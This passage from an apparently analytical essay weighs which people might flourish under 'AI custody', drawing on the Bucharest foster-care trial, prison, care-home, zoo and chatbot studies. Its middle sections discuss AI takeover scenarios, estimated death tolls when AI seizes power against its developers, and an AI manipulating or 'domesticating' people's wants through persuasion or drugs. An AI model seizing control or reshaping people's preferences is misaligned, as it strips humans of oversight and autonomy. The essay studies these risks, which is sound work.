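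### Bucharest's institutions and foster families

Only one of these settings has had a randomised trial in which some people left and others stayed. In 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from Bucharest's six institutions for young children. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family. They had already excluded children with genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. Because chance decided who left, differences between the groups could not be due to the healthiest or most appealing children finding homes first.

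The institutions provided food and shelter but little individual attention. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports 12 children per caregiver. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes many such institutions as highly regimented, with children left alone for long periods.

At 54 months, children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay and 109 for children who had always lived with their families in Bucharest. Charles Nelson and colleagues, who reported these figures in 2007, also compared the foster children by their age when they joined a family:

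| Age at placement | Average IQ at 42 months | Average IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94 | 85 |
| 18 to 24 months | 89 | 87 |
| 24 to 30 months | 80 | 78 |
| Over 30 months | 80 | 72 |

Children who moved before the age of two did clearly better. Those who moved after 30 months scored about the same at 54 months as children assigned to stay in the institutions. But the lottery determined only whether a child moved, not when. Children who moved late had also spent longer in an institution, so the table can't show whether the damage depends on the child's age or the length of the deprivation. Each row also covers only about 10 to 20 children. Other outcomes had different age cutoffs, and for some, including most psychiatric problems, age at placement made no clear difference.

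Foster care still had benefits at 16, judging by the title of *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. By then the groups had become less distinct. The researchers did not stop families from taking in children assigned to stay in institutions, and *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that, by about 12, the children had spent anywhere from 4 to 100% of their lives in institutions. Some foster placements also broke down, according to *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*. Comparing children by their original assignment is fair, but it probably makes the benefit of living in a family look smaller than it is. Many children had also left the study, and only 89 of the original 136 took part in the language assessment at 18 described in *Psychosocial deprivation and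 receptive language ability*.

Children fared differently even after severe deprivation. In 2017, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported on Romanian children adopted by British families. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution had more lasting problems than the others, but about a fifth of this group had no serious problem at any assessment, and nobody yet knows what protected them.

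### Personal predictors, ranked

Researchers in these fields measure different outcomes, so any ranking of predictors across settings is a judgement. This ranking starts with the predictors that recur in the most settings and have the most consistent evidence.

| Rank | Predictor of doing well | Where it appears | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotional stability and good earlier mental health | Prisons, Antarctic crews, care homes | Some studies measure the same distress twice, as cause and as outcome |
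| 2 | Close relationships | Care homes, children's institutions, the Mars crew | Unhappy people may withdraw from others |
| 3 | Self-control and low aggression | Prisons, with a parallel in male zoo chimpanzees | The main outcome in prisons is rule-breaking |
| 4 | Wanting about as much control as the place allows | Care homes | Few direct tests, with mixed results |

Evidence from the Mars crew only weakly supports the second item. The others talked most to men C and D, who coped best, but A reported no distress even though nobody named him as a frequent companion.

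Several other traits predict good outcomes in one setting but not in others. Younger prisoners break more rules, but autonomy seems to matter equally to care home residents of different ages. Extraversion may be a drawback in Antarctica. The evidence that acceptance helps comes only from care homes, where the situation is usually permanent, and acceptance might be less useful to someone who could leave or improve the place. Men may mind being controlled more than women do, but the prison and crew studies can't confirm this because most of their subjects were men.

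Early care doesn't fit into the ranking because only the studies of children tested it. It has the strongest evidence of any factor here, because a lottery decided which children went to families. The results agree with those from monkeys and voles, in which early deprivation did harm that later improvements could not always undo.

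## Judging which people would flourish in AI custody

Marvin Minsky warned in 1970 that once computers had control, people might never get it back and "would survive at their sufferance". He said that if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks how people would live if machines did all the necessary work. People would lose their paid jobs, and many hobbies and duties would also lose their point if a pill could keep someone fit and a machine could teach a child better than its parents. Bostrom thinks that pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, self-chosen goals such as games, and shared traditions could still fill a life. These people need not be in custody, since they might still govern themselves, but like a parrot fed from a dish, they would get what they need without working for it.

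### Would a powerful AI keep people?

Nobody can flourish in custody unless the keeper wants them alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies race to build it. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on their book's website, they note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. They think an AI would have no use for people and probably wouldn't care about them even slightly.

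Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) is less pessimistic. Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, humanity would die out in about 25% of cases. In the other cases about 35% of people would die, which brings the expected death toll to roughly half of everyone alive. Greenblatt doesn't put the figure higher because keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources such an AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. But an AI that cared so little might destroy the biosphere and keep the survivors in a shelter. John-Clark Levin replied in 2026 that people would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. All of this is guesswork, as Greenblatt admits.

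*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that people will probably survive and live well but have no power. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat, milk and eggs. It argues that a superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. That would remove one cause of bad treatment, but people could still suffer from neglect and ignorance, as zoo elephants died early even though zookeepers did not want to harm them.

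Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* questions whether AI would want to dominate people, since it did not evolve through natural selection, which tends to favour ruthless competition. But an AI could keep people in custody without wanting to dominate them, just as zoos control animals' lives partly to look after them.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. It might treat people well in the hope that a more powerful successor will treat it well, though it would probably put its own needs first. Van Belle also expects it to judge individuals separately from humanity as a whole. If so, how someone fared in custody could depend on the AI's approval as well as their own temperament. Van Belle acknowledges that no empirical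 evidence supports these principles.

### Two kinds of custody

AI custody meant to keep people alive could take very different forms. In *provision-only custody*, AI systems would supply food, housing, medicine and safety, and would decide where people lived, whom they lived with and how they spent the day. In *custody with choice*, people would have the same protection but could also move between places, choose their companions and take on difficult work with real results. They would still be in custody because the AI could withdraw any of this, and anyone who thinks freedom requires having no master, even a kind one, would call them unfree.

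Provision-only custody consists mainly of what Browning and Veit call "freedoms from", while custody with choice adds many "freedoms to". They describe an experiment in which monkeys could change the light level in their enclosure with a switch. The monkeys turned the light up when it was low and down when it was high, which suggests that they valued the control more than any particular brightness. Some animals will also work for food, for example by solving a puzzle feeder, when they could get it without working. They might value the control or just enjoy having something to do, but both explanations favour custody with choice.

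### Which traits would help or harm

The table's predictions for both kinds of custody are based on evidence from animals and from people in institutions. No study has tested any of these predictions directly.

| Trait | Provision-only custody | Custody with choice | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | Worse | Little effect, if there are enough places to go | Animal data, from comparing carnivore species |
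| Strong need for occupation | Worse | Better, if the work is hard enough | Both, but the human data are thin |
| Strong wish for control | Worse | Better | Human data, with mixed results |
| Sociability | Depends on the company provided | Better | Both, but they conflict |
| Frailty | Better | Better, if help comes with the choices | Both, but indirect |
| Entry in early childhood | Worse, if care is impersonal | Better, if each child has a devoted carer | Both |
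| Long experience of freedom | Worse, at least at first | Easier | Animal data, which conflict |
| Objection to being kept at all | Worse | Worse | Neither |

Emotional stability and close relationships, which predicted doing well in several kinds of institution, should help in either kind of custody.

The evidence on restlessness compares species, so it can't show that a restless person would do worse than a placid one. The evidence on control is more useful because it compares people within care homes, where those who wanted more freedom did better if they had it. But care home residents are mostly old and often ill, and a healthy 30-year-old might mind losing control much more.

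Sociable people might do well in a large community and badly in a small one, which would fit the opposite results for extraverted zoo gorillas and extraverted Antarctic crew members. A custodian that chose everyone's companions could therefore make sociability an advantage or a drawback.

Frail people have the most to gain from a keeper and the least independence to lose, because they already depend on others. An AI might look after them more reliably than an overworked nurse. But good care could change what they need. If the AI restored a frail woman's health, the quiet room that had suited her might become too dull, and the AI would have to notice this and offer her more to do.

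People who grew up in custody might find it easier to bear than those who entered as adults, just as hand-reared starlings coped better with cages than wild-caught ones. But the children in Bucharest's institutions suffered lasting harm from a lack of individual care. The outcome for young children would depend heavily on whether an AI could give the kind of care a devoted parent gives, and nobody has tested that over a whole childhood.

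Animal studies disagree on whether having once lived free makes captivity harder, since dolphins did better if born in captivity and Asian elephants did worse. No study of people has separated the effects of losing an earlier free life from the other shocks of entering an institution. Even if people born in custody were calmer, they might be less able to leave. Browning and Veit point out that captive animals can lose the ability to act independently, and that training before release helps them survive in the wild.

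The most reasonable guess is that provision-only custody would best suit frail people who want to be looked after and who have friends or family nearby. It would probably be hardest on healthy, energetic adults used to running their own lives, and on young children if nobody gave them individual attention. Custody with choice should suit many more people, though perhaps not those who could never accept having a keeper.

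### How an AI keeper would differ from a zoo

Zookeepers often choose enrichment by trial and error and give the same kind to a whole group. An AI system could track each person's sleep, health and mood, and adjust their care daily. It might then keep the demands on each person close to what they could manage, as Lawton and Nahemow's model implies it should. Traits that predict trouble under uniform care would matter less, just as being a browser should matter less for a giraffe that gets enough leaves.

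The AI would still need to know what to aim for. Suppose a man wants to climb mountains alone, and the AI calculates that he will probably die doing it. If it cared mainly about survival, it would keep him at home. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist people's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who should decide what flourishing is: individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. These questions have no agreed answers. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the related danger that a capable AI might solve so many problems that people had no meaningful challenges left.

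Unlike parrots and giraffes, people can also say what is wrong. Zoos took decades to improve the giraffe's diet, whereas a person could ask for different food at the first meal. But complaining only helps if the keeper responds, and people don't always know why they are unhappy. They may also hide their complaints from a keeper they depend on, as one member of the simulated Mars mission may have hidden his distress from the researchers.

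A larger difficulty is that there might be no free people left for comparison. Researchers could compare people in custody with records of earlier generations, but medicine and technology would have changed since then. Any people who refused custody would probably differ from the rest in temperament and health from the start. A lottery that assigned people to different kinds of custody, much as one assigned children in Bucharest to foster care, would show which kind was better. It could show whether custody itself did harm only if it also let some people live freely. The custodian would have to allow the experiment and might have an interest in the result, as zoos do when they study their own animals.

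### What contentment would show

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. People in AI custody who said they were satisfied might have everything they needed, or they might have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Some care home residents cope by adjusting to what they can't change, and that may well be good for them. Someone who is happy again years after losing a leg isn't mistaken about being happy, but that doesn't mean losing the leg did them no harm.

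Browning and Veit discuss two stories that sharpen this problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user a pleasant life in which every achievement is an illusion. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*, aliens put a human couple on display and keep them busy managing investments that supposedly await them on Earth. The couple enjoy the work and celebrate their successes. Many readers feel that something is missing from both lives, but Browning and Veit are not convinced that the stories prove human welfare requires autonomy. Vonnegut's story also illustrates how easily an AI keeper could make people feel they had choices without giving them any real choice.

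A custodian might also manipulate what people want, and Bouneffouf and colleagues warn that AI could "domesticate" humans this way. Farmers needed many generations to breed calmer cattle, but an AI might achieve a similar result within one lifetime through persuasion or drugs. A survey would then measure how well the AI had changed people's minds instead of how well it had met their needs. In its estimates, Redwood Research counts rewiring everyone's brains to approve of the AI as a form of death.

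Bouneffouf and colleagues propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats weaker agents, and expect an AI that passes to avoid domesticating people. But their formula requires the AI to score high on controlling weaker agents and using them for its own ends, and to show only a limited amount of care, so an AI could pass and still be a bad custodian.

People could try both kinds of custody, and ideally life outside, and then choose, which would help show whether their contentment is informed. Welfare scientists use similar preference tests to find out which foods or surroundings animals like. A person's choice to return after a year of living freely would be better evidence for custody than the contentment of somebody who had never known anything else. However, ending a trial that people enjoyed might harm them, as the end of the student visits may have done in Schulz's retirement home. Observers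 should also look at sleep, illness and whether people still start new projects, since a person can be content while declining.

### Is dependence already normal?

Most people already rely on others for nearly everything. Browning and Veit note that people willingly give up many freedoms for society's protection and resources. *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, a comment on an online forum, says that most people were raised by powerful beings, their parents, and would probably have mixed feelings about being an AI's pet. For a baby or a patient in intensive care, depending on a kind and competent provider is clearly good.

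Some evidence also suggests that people can cope with not having to earn a living. In 2020 the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players more than a decade later. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, about a 2026 book by Gregory Stock, presents a less comfortable version of the argument, in which a superintelligence has no need to enslave people because they are already bowing to it.

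These examples are good evidence against the claim that provision itself is harmful, but weak evidence about the effects of control. A lottery winner can move house, change jobs or give the money away. Parents normally prepare their children to leave, and a supermarket can't decide where its customers live. The argument is therefore strongest for custody with choice and for people who already need daily care, and much weaker for a healthy adult who could never leave.

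### Chatbot users

The closest thing to present-day evidence comes from people who use AI chatbots for conversation and support. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

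On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, a change of season could explain both results. Participants who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse.

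With the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences in loneliness were a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But people spent longer with the voices than with text, so adjusting for time spent loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

Fang and colleagues also looked for characteristics that went with better or worse outcomes:

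| Characteristic of the user | Outcome after four weeks |
|---|---|
| Tends to form strong attachments | Lonelier |
| Avoids their own emotions | Lonelier |
| Older | More emotionally dependent on the chatbot |
| Had used companion chatbots before | More dependent, with more compulsive or harmful use |
| Trusted the chatbot more | More dependent, with more compulsive or harmful use |
| Saw the chatbot as a friend | Less time with people, and more dependent |
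| Felt empathy for the chatbot | Less lonely |

The researchers described these analyses as exploratory. They asked about trust, friendship and empathy only at the end, so trust might have caused dependence or resulted from it. People's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than anything in the table did.

Other research on AI companions is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, though they followed users for only a week. In 2025 Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 users of the companion service Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, and those who did so tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily and had little support from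 other people. The survey can't show whether the chatbot made them unhappy or unhappy people sought it out. But if heavy use is harmful, a custodian that offered its own company in place of human friends might harm lonely people most.

All of this evidence comes from conditions very different from custody. The average participant in the four-week trial used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, about two and a half hours in total, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's best, and did not control anyone's food, home, money or friends. A closer test would let AI systems run volunteers' homes, meals and daily schedules for a year, and would randomly assign how many decisions each volunteer kept. To be ethical, it would have to let people leave whenever they liked, so it could not show how they would respond to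 a keeper they could never escape.
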